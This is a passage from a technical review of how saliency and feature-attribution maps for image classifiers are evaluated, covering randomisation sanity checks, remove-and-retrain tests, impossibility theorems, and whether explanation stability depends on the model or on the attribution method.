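Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks that an edge detector would fail. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map barely changes, it cannot show what the network learned. They randomised the layers cumulatively from output to input, comparing the new map with the original at each stage. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

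The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, but the Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of the absolute scores stayed close to the original. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

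For a linear model f(x) = Σ w_i x_i and a black reference input, Integrated Gradients gives pixel i the score w_i x_i, which is zero for every black pixel. Suppose two such models have unrelated weights and are given the same picture of a digit, in which 80% of the pixels are black. When pixels are ranked by absolute score, those 80% tie for last place in both maps. Even if the order of the other pixels is random, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about 0.98, while the correlation between the signed scores is about zero. A study that measures stability by ranking absolute scores could therefore report very stable maps largely because the pictures have black backgrounds.

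The architecture can also produce edges in a map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a uniform region these units are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge the pattern of active units changes, and the gradient changes with it, so edges stand out even when the filter is random.

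In the second check, the researcher trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them. Adebayo and colleagues' network reached more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training data but stayed at chance on test images. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Integrated Gradients maps changed mainly in sign, and the digit was still easy to see. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so an analyst could mistake its map for a sensible explanation of a network that had learned nothing that generalised.

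### What a pass or a fail means

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that these failures may come from the choice of task. An untrained network may respond to a handwritten digit because it is the only object in the picture. A trained network should respond to the digit too, so the two networks' maps could be similar and both be correct.

They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to use something that an untrained one would not single out. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, they joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation had failed the original check but passed this one. In the examples they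 show, it marked the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one.

This evidence is a set of example maps rather than a summary score over many images, but it is enough to show that a method's result depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map that ignores the model is useless for debugging it. They worry that when the task is chosen carefully, so many methods pass that the check no longer separates good methods from bad ones.

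Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the check's scoring favours noisy maps. The check rewards low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, often measured by SSIM. One factor in SSIM contains the covariance between the two maps, so if both are random noise, the SSIM is about zero. A random number generator would therefore get close to the best possible score, although it depends on the model no more than an edge detector does. Plain gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which helps to explain their good results. An evaluator who chose the attribution method with the lowest similarity would tend to choose noisy maps, and might then conclude that every model has unstable explanations.

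Randomising from the top also leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no choice of weights above them can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong signals tend to stay strong. Suppose half of the units feeding into a neuron are at least ten times as active as the other half. Binder and colleagues proved that if the weights are random and the strong half makes a positive total contribution, the weak half matches it at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged. Randomising one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, left its class scores strongly related to the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

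Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation check with a test that blurs the highest-scoring patches of an image and measures how far the class probability falls. On three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation scored clearly better on this test than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation check. They advise using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the map depends on the weights at all, and never to rank the methods that pass.

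Later work has not always followed that advice. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight check to a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, and found low similarity between the maps made before and after randomisation. It concluded that the marked regions are what the model sees, but the result supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

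### Networks with the same outputs and different maps

A map can also change when the model's behaviour does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this by adding a constant m to every input. A unit in the first layer of a network computes wᵀx + b before its ReLU. If the inputs become x + m, changing the bias to b − wᵀm cancels the shift:

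$$w^T(x+m) + b - w^Tm = w^Tx + b$$

Everything after the first layer is then the same, and the two networks have the same output and gradients for every picture. Kindermans and colleagues used a digit classifier with 98.3% accuracy. The first version used 0 for black and 1 for white, and the second used −1 for black and 0 for white.

The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but multiplying the gradient by the input gave different ones. In the first network's inputs, the black background has the value 0, so all the credit goes to the white strokes of the digit. In the second network's inputs, the strokes have the value 0 and the credit moves to the background. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference also gave different maps, for the same reason. With a black reference, its maps were identical because the shift cancels in x − x′, the input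 minus the reference. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform shift, the maps differed even with the black reference.

This may not be a fault in Integrated Gradients. An all-zero reference is a black image in one version and a white image in the other, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference is a failure only if a researcher does not state the reference or presents the resulting map as the only correct one. The dependence is still a practical danger, because a routine choice about how to store pixels can alter a map without anyone noticing. Passing the test also proves little about what the model relies on. An edge detector passes the uniform version without using the model, because a constant shift does not move any edges.

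Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give an argument that reaches the plain gradient too. A classifier turns its logits f_i(x) into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of them all. Add any function g(x) to every logit:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

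The factor e^{g(x)} cancels, so every probability stays the same for every input. The gradient of the logit becomes

$$\nabla\left(f_i(x)+g(x)\right) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

and g can be anything. Take two classes with logits x₁ and 0. The gradient map of the first class is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ matters. Adding 100x₂ to both logits turns the map into (1, 100). The map now marks x₂ as by far the more important feature, although x₂ has no effect on any probability.

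A rapidly oscillating g would make the logit maps unstable, and a g that depends strongly on one pixel would make them concentrated. The two networks would still make the same errors on every dataset, and they would have the same adversarial accuracy because the loss and its gradient depend only on the probabilities. The stability and concentration of logit maps can therefore differ arbitrarily between two models with identical reliability.

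Taking the gradient of the log-probability instead removes the ambiguity:

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

Adding ∇g to each logit's gradient leaves the loss gradient unchanged, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so the two ∇g terms cancel. Using the loss gradient avoids this one problem, but Srinivas and Fleuret also show that loss gradients can differ greatly between models whose losses hardly differ.

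The argument proves that logit gradients can be misleading, but not that ordinary training makes them so. They usually look sensible, even though nothing in the loss forces them to. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that this is because the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an added penalty that brought the implicit model closer to the data. The gradient maps became more structured and did better in their tests, although accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. If they are right, a clear gradient map may partly reflect how well a network has learned what the images look like, rather than how it tells the classes apart.

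In practice, the choice between logits and probabilities affects how well attribution methods perform. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods in the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities, while methods like Integrated Gradients did better with logits. Results for gradient methods varied widely. Since logits often worked well, the ambiguity does not seem to ruin maps of ordinary networks, but studies that use different outputs are hard to compare.

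### The impossibility theorem

The best-known negative result about attribution comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). They consider someone who uses a feature's score to infer how the model's output would change if that feature changed somewhat. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether to raise or lower a number on the form, or an auditor whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark on an X-ray.

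The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the reference (or its average output over several references). Linearity, as Bilodeau and colleagues use the word, means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

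The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this condition. At least some of the references must lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, as a black picture normally does.

One feature is enough to see how the proof works. Let the input be x = 1 and the reference x′ = 0, and consider three models, each with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1:

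- The first rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The second rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1.
- The third rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays flat.

Completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0) = 1 for all three models, even though near x = 1 the first is increasing, the second is decreasing and the third does not respond to the feature. Models that behave identically near x = 1 can also get different scores, because changing f(0) changes the score without affecting the model near x = 1. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features, since the proof can use models that depend on only one of them.

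Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this construction works for any local behaviour and any score. They then state the consequence in terms of a test that uses only the score to decide between two kinds of behaviour. Its sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second kind when it is present, and its specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first kind is present. Each is the worst case over all models in the class, and for every such test

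$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

No test based on a complete and linear method can guarantee a better result than flipping a coin, which gives 0.5 for both and so reaches this limit.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so attribution methods might do better on networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied each chosen feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was near chance. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weak evidence about whether a map highlights the right region.

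The theorem does not rule out every way of learning how a model uses its features. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient shows whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. If the model is linear, the standard methods all recover its behaviour. One can also query the model directly instead of using a map. With ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, roughly 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a dependence on those features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

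The theorem also leaves open whether the stability or concentration of maps correlates with reliability across models people have trained. A summary of many maps could predict errors even if no single score reveals how the output responds to a feature. But the theorem removes the easiest justification for expecting such a correlation, which is that the scores show what the model depends on.

Other impossibility results make different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information. The proof assumes only that there are equally good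 models that rely on different features. Suppose a table records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and one trained model uses the first column while another uses the second. A faithful ranking must put a different column on top for each model. A ranking that stays the same across both models is wrong about at least one of them, unless it ties the two columns, in which case it is not complete because it doesn't order every pair of features. Stability here means agreement between retrained models, not stability under small changes to an input.

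### Testing a map by removing features

The most direct test of faithfulness is to remove the features that a map marks and see whether the output changes. In a deletion test, the researcher replaces pixels with grey, black or a blur, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and plots the class probability as more are replaced. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend using the probability or the accuracy, because adding the same function g of the input to every logit can change how far a logit falls without changing the class probabilities.

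Deletion has a serious weakness because the network has never seen pictures full of grey holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they removed 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still there, and the original network had failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

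Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the uninformative features first, and removed features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not drop until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

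On ImageNet and two other photograph collections, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of an image, also did no better than random. When applied to the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, it did worse than a single map. Such averaging reliably makes maps more stable, so a more stable map is not necessarily better at showing what the model relies on. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps.

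ROAR also has weaknesses. It measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that produced the maps, and the retrained network may learn to use features that the original never used. If two features carry the same information, removing only one may not lower accuracy, even if the original network relied entirely on the one removed. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, and Hooker and colleagues needed 540 altered datasets.

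The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a map follows the outline of a bird, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) tested this by training a network on the removal masks, with no pixel values. The masks contained almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. The paper proposes an alternative, ROAD, which fills the holes with noisy estimates of the missing pixels to make the holes' shape harder to detect.

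Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR and ROAD are both biased towards blurry maps. They removed half of each picture in a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels, but 28% when they removed a single random rectangle. Neither choice used any knowledge of the model, yet ROAR would score the rectangle as a much better explanation. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can recover from scattered gaps more easily than from one large gap.

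Song and colleagues then blurred the maps produced by existing methods. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, though many of the differences were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing improved its own method's ROAR result. The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may be partly due to the same bias, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the picture.

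ROAR can reward a map for marking what is informative in the data, even when the model relies on something else. In a small example from Song and colleagues, each picture has two pixels. The label equals the first pixel, and the second is random. One model's map marks the first pixel and another's marks the second. If a fixed map that always marks the first pixel replaces both, retrained accuracy falls to chance. That is the best possible ROAR result, but the map no longer depends on the model.

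Infidelity is a measure that avoids ranking and retraining. Yeh and colleagues introduced it together with max-sensitivity. For a random change I to the input and an attribution map φ, it is

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^T\phi - \left(f(x)-f(x-I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

The first term is the change in output that the map predicts, and the second is the actual change. A linear model with its weights as the map has an infidelity of zero. The weakness of this measure is that the result depends on which changes the researcher samples, and large changes again produce unfamiliar inputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that smoothing a map can, under certain conditions, lower its max-sensitivity without increasing its infidelity. So a more stable map is not necessarily less faithful by this measure, although SmoothGrad's smoothed maps were no better than random by ROAR. Sarpong and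 Commey also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that the attribution method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure was often ranked last by another.

### Unstated choices behind the failures

Sarpong and Commey trace many of these problems to choices that researchers make but don't report. Their taxonomy lists five such choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to use, which path to follow from the reference to the input, how to generate altered copies of the input, and what quantity to conserve when passing scores back through the layers. For example, the input-shift failures come from the choice of reference, and the unfamiliar pictures in a deletion test come from the method of altering the input. They connect Guided Backpropagation's failure under randomisation to its modified rule for passing gradients backwards.

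The taxonomy also helps explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Methods that use different references or different meanings of absence compute different quantities, so we should not expect them to agree. Disagreement is more worrying between methods that use the same reference and the same meaning of absence.

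They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It includes reporting which output is being explained, so that readers know whether a map came from logits or probabilities, and any smoothing applied to the map, so that they can identify the blur that improves ROAR scores. The checklist also includes at least one randomisation check, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and a statement of the known failures that might apply. Their own table loses some detail by listing Integrated Gradients as passing both randomisation checks, although Adebayo and colleagues found that its signs changed while the outline of the object remained.

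Complete reporting makes honest mistakes easier to find, but it protects less against developers who want to mislead, because they can train a model to produce harmless-looking maps without changing its behaviour.

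## Does stability belong to the model or to the attribution method?

Any stability score depends on both a model and an attribution method. To see what the score says about the model, write the score of model M under method a as a sum:

$$S_{M,a} = \mu + m_M + t_a + u_{M,a}$$

Here μ is the average over all models and methods, m_M is the part due to model M, t_a is the part due to method a, and u_{M,a} is what remains for that pair.

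A large t_a doesn't change how models rank against each other. If Grad-CAM adds 0.2 to every network's score, the order of the networks stays the same. But if u is large compared with the differences in m, two methods can rank the same models in different orders, so a stability score doesn't describe the model alone.

### Two methods, two rankings

The ICML position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) reports such a change of order among three networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. Each network had an AUC above 0.99, meaning it almost always scored an image from the class in question above an image from another class.

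They used two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each location in a channel by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives the whole channel one weight, which it calculates with higher derivatives. Stability here means stability under further training, not under changes to the input. For the first ten passes through the data, only the output layer learned. For the next ten, the whole network did. Elangovan and Ting compared the maps of each X-ray from pass 8 and pass 19, using the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The score is the Jaccard overlap of the regions above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

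| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The most stable model is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability should either name the attribution method or hold under at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. They also want medical device makers to specify the method when they apply for approval, and to revalidate the device if they change it.

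The reversal is less complete than they suggest, since ResNet50V2 is last under both methods. The order of the other two depends partly on how the classes are weighted. Tuberculosis makes up 4% of the test images but more than half of the weight in these averages. If every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, a difference they rate as negligible in their appendix. Pneumonia is the only class in which the top two networks change places.

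A map may also change because it correctly reflects a change in the network. InceptionV3's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.77 to 0.97 between the two passes, so we would expect some of its maps to change. Elangovan and Ting appear to have trained each network only once, so a second run might have produced a different order.

The Feature Attribution Stability Suite, the benchmark by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, provides better evidence for a reversal. It applies four attribution methods to four networks trained on ImageNet. One of the methods, GradientSHAP, approximates SHAP with gradients. The benchmark leaves the networks unchanged and makes five changes to each picture: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and JPEG compression.

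The best-supported scores are those for noise on ImageNet, where 70% to 73% of the pictures kept their predicted class in every network. The supplement by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar gives these overall scores, with higher values for more stable maps:

| Network | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.877 | 0.470 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.915 | 0.490 |
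| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.613 | 0.568 | 0.897 | 0.470 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.768 | 0.626 | 0.822 | 0.570 |

ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has the most stable maps under three methods and the least stable under Grad-CAM. It leads ResNet-50 by 0.126 with Integrated Gradients but trails it by 0.055 with Grad-CAM. The ranking also depends on the dataset. With noise on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, ViT-B/16 is first under Grad-CAM and last under LIME.

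*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) also found that the least stable method depends on the network. Grad-CAM++ had a max-sensitivity of 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. On Swin-B, another transformer, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM, but VarGrad reached 73.5. Max-sensitivity depends on the scale of the map, so part of these increases may come from larger attribution scores rather than from changes in which regions the map highlights.

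### How large is the method's share?

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar draw a stronger conclusion from their benchmark, which is that stability is mainly a property of the method. Grad-CAM had the highest overall score for every combination of network and dataset. On average it beat Integrated Gradients by 0.21, while they put the largest difference between networks under a single method at 0.09. The ImageNet averages are:

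| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation, rescaled | Top-100 overlap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM probably leads in large part because its maps are coarse. On the convolutional networks, it computes a 7 by 7 grid and stretches it to 224 by 224 pixels, so changes smaller than a grid cell largely average out. This makes a map stable whether or not it marks what the network relies on.

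The rank correlations are easy to misread because they are rescaled to (ρ + 1)/2. Integrated Gradients' 0.603 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.21. A correlation that low means most of the order of its scores was lost, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe the order as preserved.

Results in the supplement exceed the limit of 0.09. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM's average ranges from 0.555 for ResNet-50 to 0.719 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a spread of 0.16. The average gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients there is only 0.13. The choice of method has a large effect in this benchmark, but not always a larger one than the choice of network.

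For two of the three datasets, the networks were also not set up for the task. The CIFAR-10 pictures, enlarged sevenfold, went through networks that still had their 1,000 ImageNet classes. For COCO, each network had a new output layer for 80 categories but was not trained on the new pictures, so the layer's weights were presumably random. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar reply that the comparison is fair because the original and the altered picture go through the same network. That holds for comparing the maps, but the maps explain outputs that nobody would use, so these scores are weak evidence about reliability.

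The benchmark's figures for how many pictures kept their predicted class are also inconsistent. The main paper gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet, but its highest figures for the five changes, across all networks and datasets, average 41% (88.1%, 0.6%, 9.0%, 94.4% and 11.7%), so no dataset could average 63.3% over all five. In the supplement, 63.3% is the mean for rotation and noise alone, which explains the discrepancy. Over all five changes, the ImageNet average is about 25%, slightly below the 27% for COCO, although the paper presents ImageNet as the dataset on which predictions held up best.

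For the other three changes, fewer than 0.1% of ImageNet pictures kept their class. This may point to a processing error, because moderate JPEG compression usually affects a classifier less than heavy noise does. The paper also states that every score is based on at least 553 pairs, but 0.1% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures is ten. Only the results for rotation and noise deserve much weight.

### Disagreement about a single prediction

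Methods also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often seen this. The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. For an ImageNet classifier, the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had an average correlation of 0.001. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored patches of the picture, had a correlation of 0.90.

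The disagreement follows a pattern. On tabular data about criminal defendants, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. We would expect this if the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. Disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression, which led Krishna and colleagues to suggest that it may grow with a model's complexity. Explanations of language models that summarise text can also disagree. In *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), LIME's ranking of the words had a correlation of only 0.1 with a ranking by the model's attention weights.

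None of this shows that the methods would rank models differently by stability. Two methods can give unrelated maps of every picture, and one network's maps can still change less than another's under both. The disagreement problem makes it risky to treat "the explanation" as a single thing that is stable or unstable, but only comparing models under each method can show whether their ranking depends on the method.

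### Changes with no change to the input

SHAP maps can change when someone runs the software again. To estimate a prediction with some features hidden, SHAP fills in their values from a random sample of the training data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated this source of variation from the randomness in training. In one set of runs, they redrew the sample but kept the same trained model. In another, they retrained the model but kept SHAP's random choices fixed.

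The main source of variation in the explanations depended on the dataset. It was retraining for two small datasets, one of 988 loan applicants and one of 392 patients. For a census dataset of 45,960 people, the trained models varied less, and SHAP's sample of 100 people became the main source. Neural networks had less consistent explanations than decision trees, so a comparison of stability between the two could partly reflect how much each varies between runs.

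The L2 distance between repeated explanations was often close to zero even when the three highest-ranked features changed. In the loan data, one feature was clearly the most important and the next few were nearly tied, so tiny changes in their scores reordered them. For one confident prediction of high credit risk, two runs on the same model shared no top-three features. Predictions with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 had smaller score changes on average, but their scores were also smaller, and the ranks still changed.

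Hwang and colleagues report that disagreement about the top three features often came close to a random benchmark. They generated the benchmark by randomly varying a shared feature order, rather than shuffling the features completely, and chose the amount of variation to match what they had observed. Some of the closeness therefore results from how they built the benchmark. The changes in the top features are real, but the benchmark doesn't measure how far they are from chance.

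Evaluators who compare models should first measure how much stability varies between training runs of the same network. If two runs differ by 0.05, a difference of 0.05 between two architectures is no evidence that one is more stable.

### The reference input can reverse an order

Integrated Gradients has no random sampling, but it needs a reference input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar. Zero is not a neutral reference for this feature, because a blood sugar of zero would be fatal. Whatever reference is used, a patient whose blood sugar equals it would get an attribution of zero for that feature, just as a black pixel does when the reference is a black image.

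Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternative reference images, and each had a drawback. The image farthest from the original avoids matching its pixel values, but it contains a lot of information about the original and so doesn't represent absence. A blurred copy favours fine detail. Random noise can match some pixels by accident, and correcting this by averaging over many references requires more computation. They name no best choice, and tests that remove the highest-scoring pixels did not settle the matter, partly because the blurred reference did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring.

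The reference can also decide which of two models looks more stable. Take model A with output x₁x₂ and model B with output 2x₁ + 2x₂, and use the reference (c, c). For model A, the Integrated Gradients scores are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1-c)(x_2+c) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2-c)(x_1+c)$$

Model B's scores are 2(x₁ − c) and 2(x₂ − c). At the input (1, 1), a small change of size s moves B's map by exactly 2s, whatever c is. With c = 0, both of A's scores are x₁x₂/2, and the same change moves A's map by at most s. With c = 3, a change of size s that raises x₁ and lowers x₂ equally moves A's map by 3s. Model A is therefore more stable than B with the reference (0, 0) and less stable with (3, 3), although neither model has changed. An evaluator can check whether the ranking depends on the reference by repeating the comparison with more than one, as *TriGuard* does with two.

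### Inputs that the model treats alike

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, want to remove the model's part from the score. Like Agarwal and colleagues, they argue that a map may rightly change when the model treats two similar-looking inputs differently. Keeping the predicted class is not enough for them. They count an input x̃ as similar to x only if it is close to x and gives nearly the same logit f_y for the predicted class:

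$$|f_y(x)-f_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde{x}-x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Their score, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the map of x and the maps of such inputs:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\,\|e(x)-e(\tilde{x})\|_2$$

A lower value means a more stable map. To find similar inputs, they trained a separate image generator for each picture on about 1,500 copies of it, and added loss terms for the logit and the predicted class.

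They tested the score on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained network for each. The badly trained networks had only one or two passes through the data and reached 69%, 57% and 77% accuracy, against 99%, 84% and 95% for the well-trained ones. Under an older sensitivity measure, the stability ranking of the attribution methods depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, for example, Integrated Gradients was the least stable for the well-trained network but fourth best for the badly trained one. Under OSR, the ranking on each dataset was the same for both networks.

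This supports using OSR to compare methods, but it does not settle whether OSR can compare models. The ranking of methods can differ between two networks even if the same network is more stable under every method, and a consistent ranking does not guarantee that the same network is more stable under every method. If Kiourti and colleagues had removed the model's influence completely, OSR could not track reliability at all. OSR may instead remove only the part of stability that overlaps with adversarial accuracy, in which case any remaining differences between models might well provide information that adversarial accuracy does not.

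The requirement of similar outputs is looser in practice than it sounds. The pictures shown allow a logit difference of up to 5. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's logit divides its odds by about 148, which would reduce a confidence of 99.9% to 87%. Logits are also a doubtful measure of similarity. Adding the same function to all of them, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's argument, could change which inputs count as similar without changing the model's behaviour. Using probabilities or differences between logits would avoid this.

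### Fixing the method in advance

An evaluator could reply that the comparison is still fair if everyone uses the same method. Elangovan and Ting answer that there is no agreed way to match methods to networks, and that stability under one method does not imply stability under another. Both points are right, but they only refute general claims about stable explanations. Once the evaluator has fixed the method, the reference, the layer, the input changes and the distance measure, the score depends only on the model and the test data. It could predict errors or accuracy on shifted data even if every other attribution method ranked the models differently.

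The evaluator has to choose the attribution method and the distance before seeing the outcome. Four methods and three distances give 12 possible scores. If all 12 were useless and independent, the chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Real scores overlap, which lowers this figure, but a researcher who reports only the best one still overstates the evidence. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the score on one set of models and testing it on another.

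The method also has to compute the same thing in every model. This is easiest when the models share an architecture and differ only in their training. It is harder when comparing a convolutional network with a transformer, because Grad-CAM takes its map from a convolutional layer in the first and a transformer block in the second. ViT-B/16's last place under Grad-CAM might come from this difference rather than from its reliability.

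Adversarial accuracy also depends on the choice of attack, but every attack within the same bound gives an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy within that bound, so an evaluator can run several and keep the lowest result. Stability scores from different attribution methods don't estimate a common quantity. When they conflict, the evaluator can choose between them only by checking which one predicts the model's failures.

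## Must a model that resists attack have stable maps?

A model can resist attack without having stable maps, or have stable maps without resisting attack, and one small example of each is enough to show this. A stability score may therefore add information to adversarial accuracy. In trained networks, though, the two properties often appear together, partly because an output that curves little as the input changes helps with both.

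### A stable map on a fragile model

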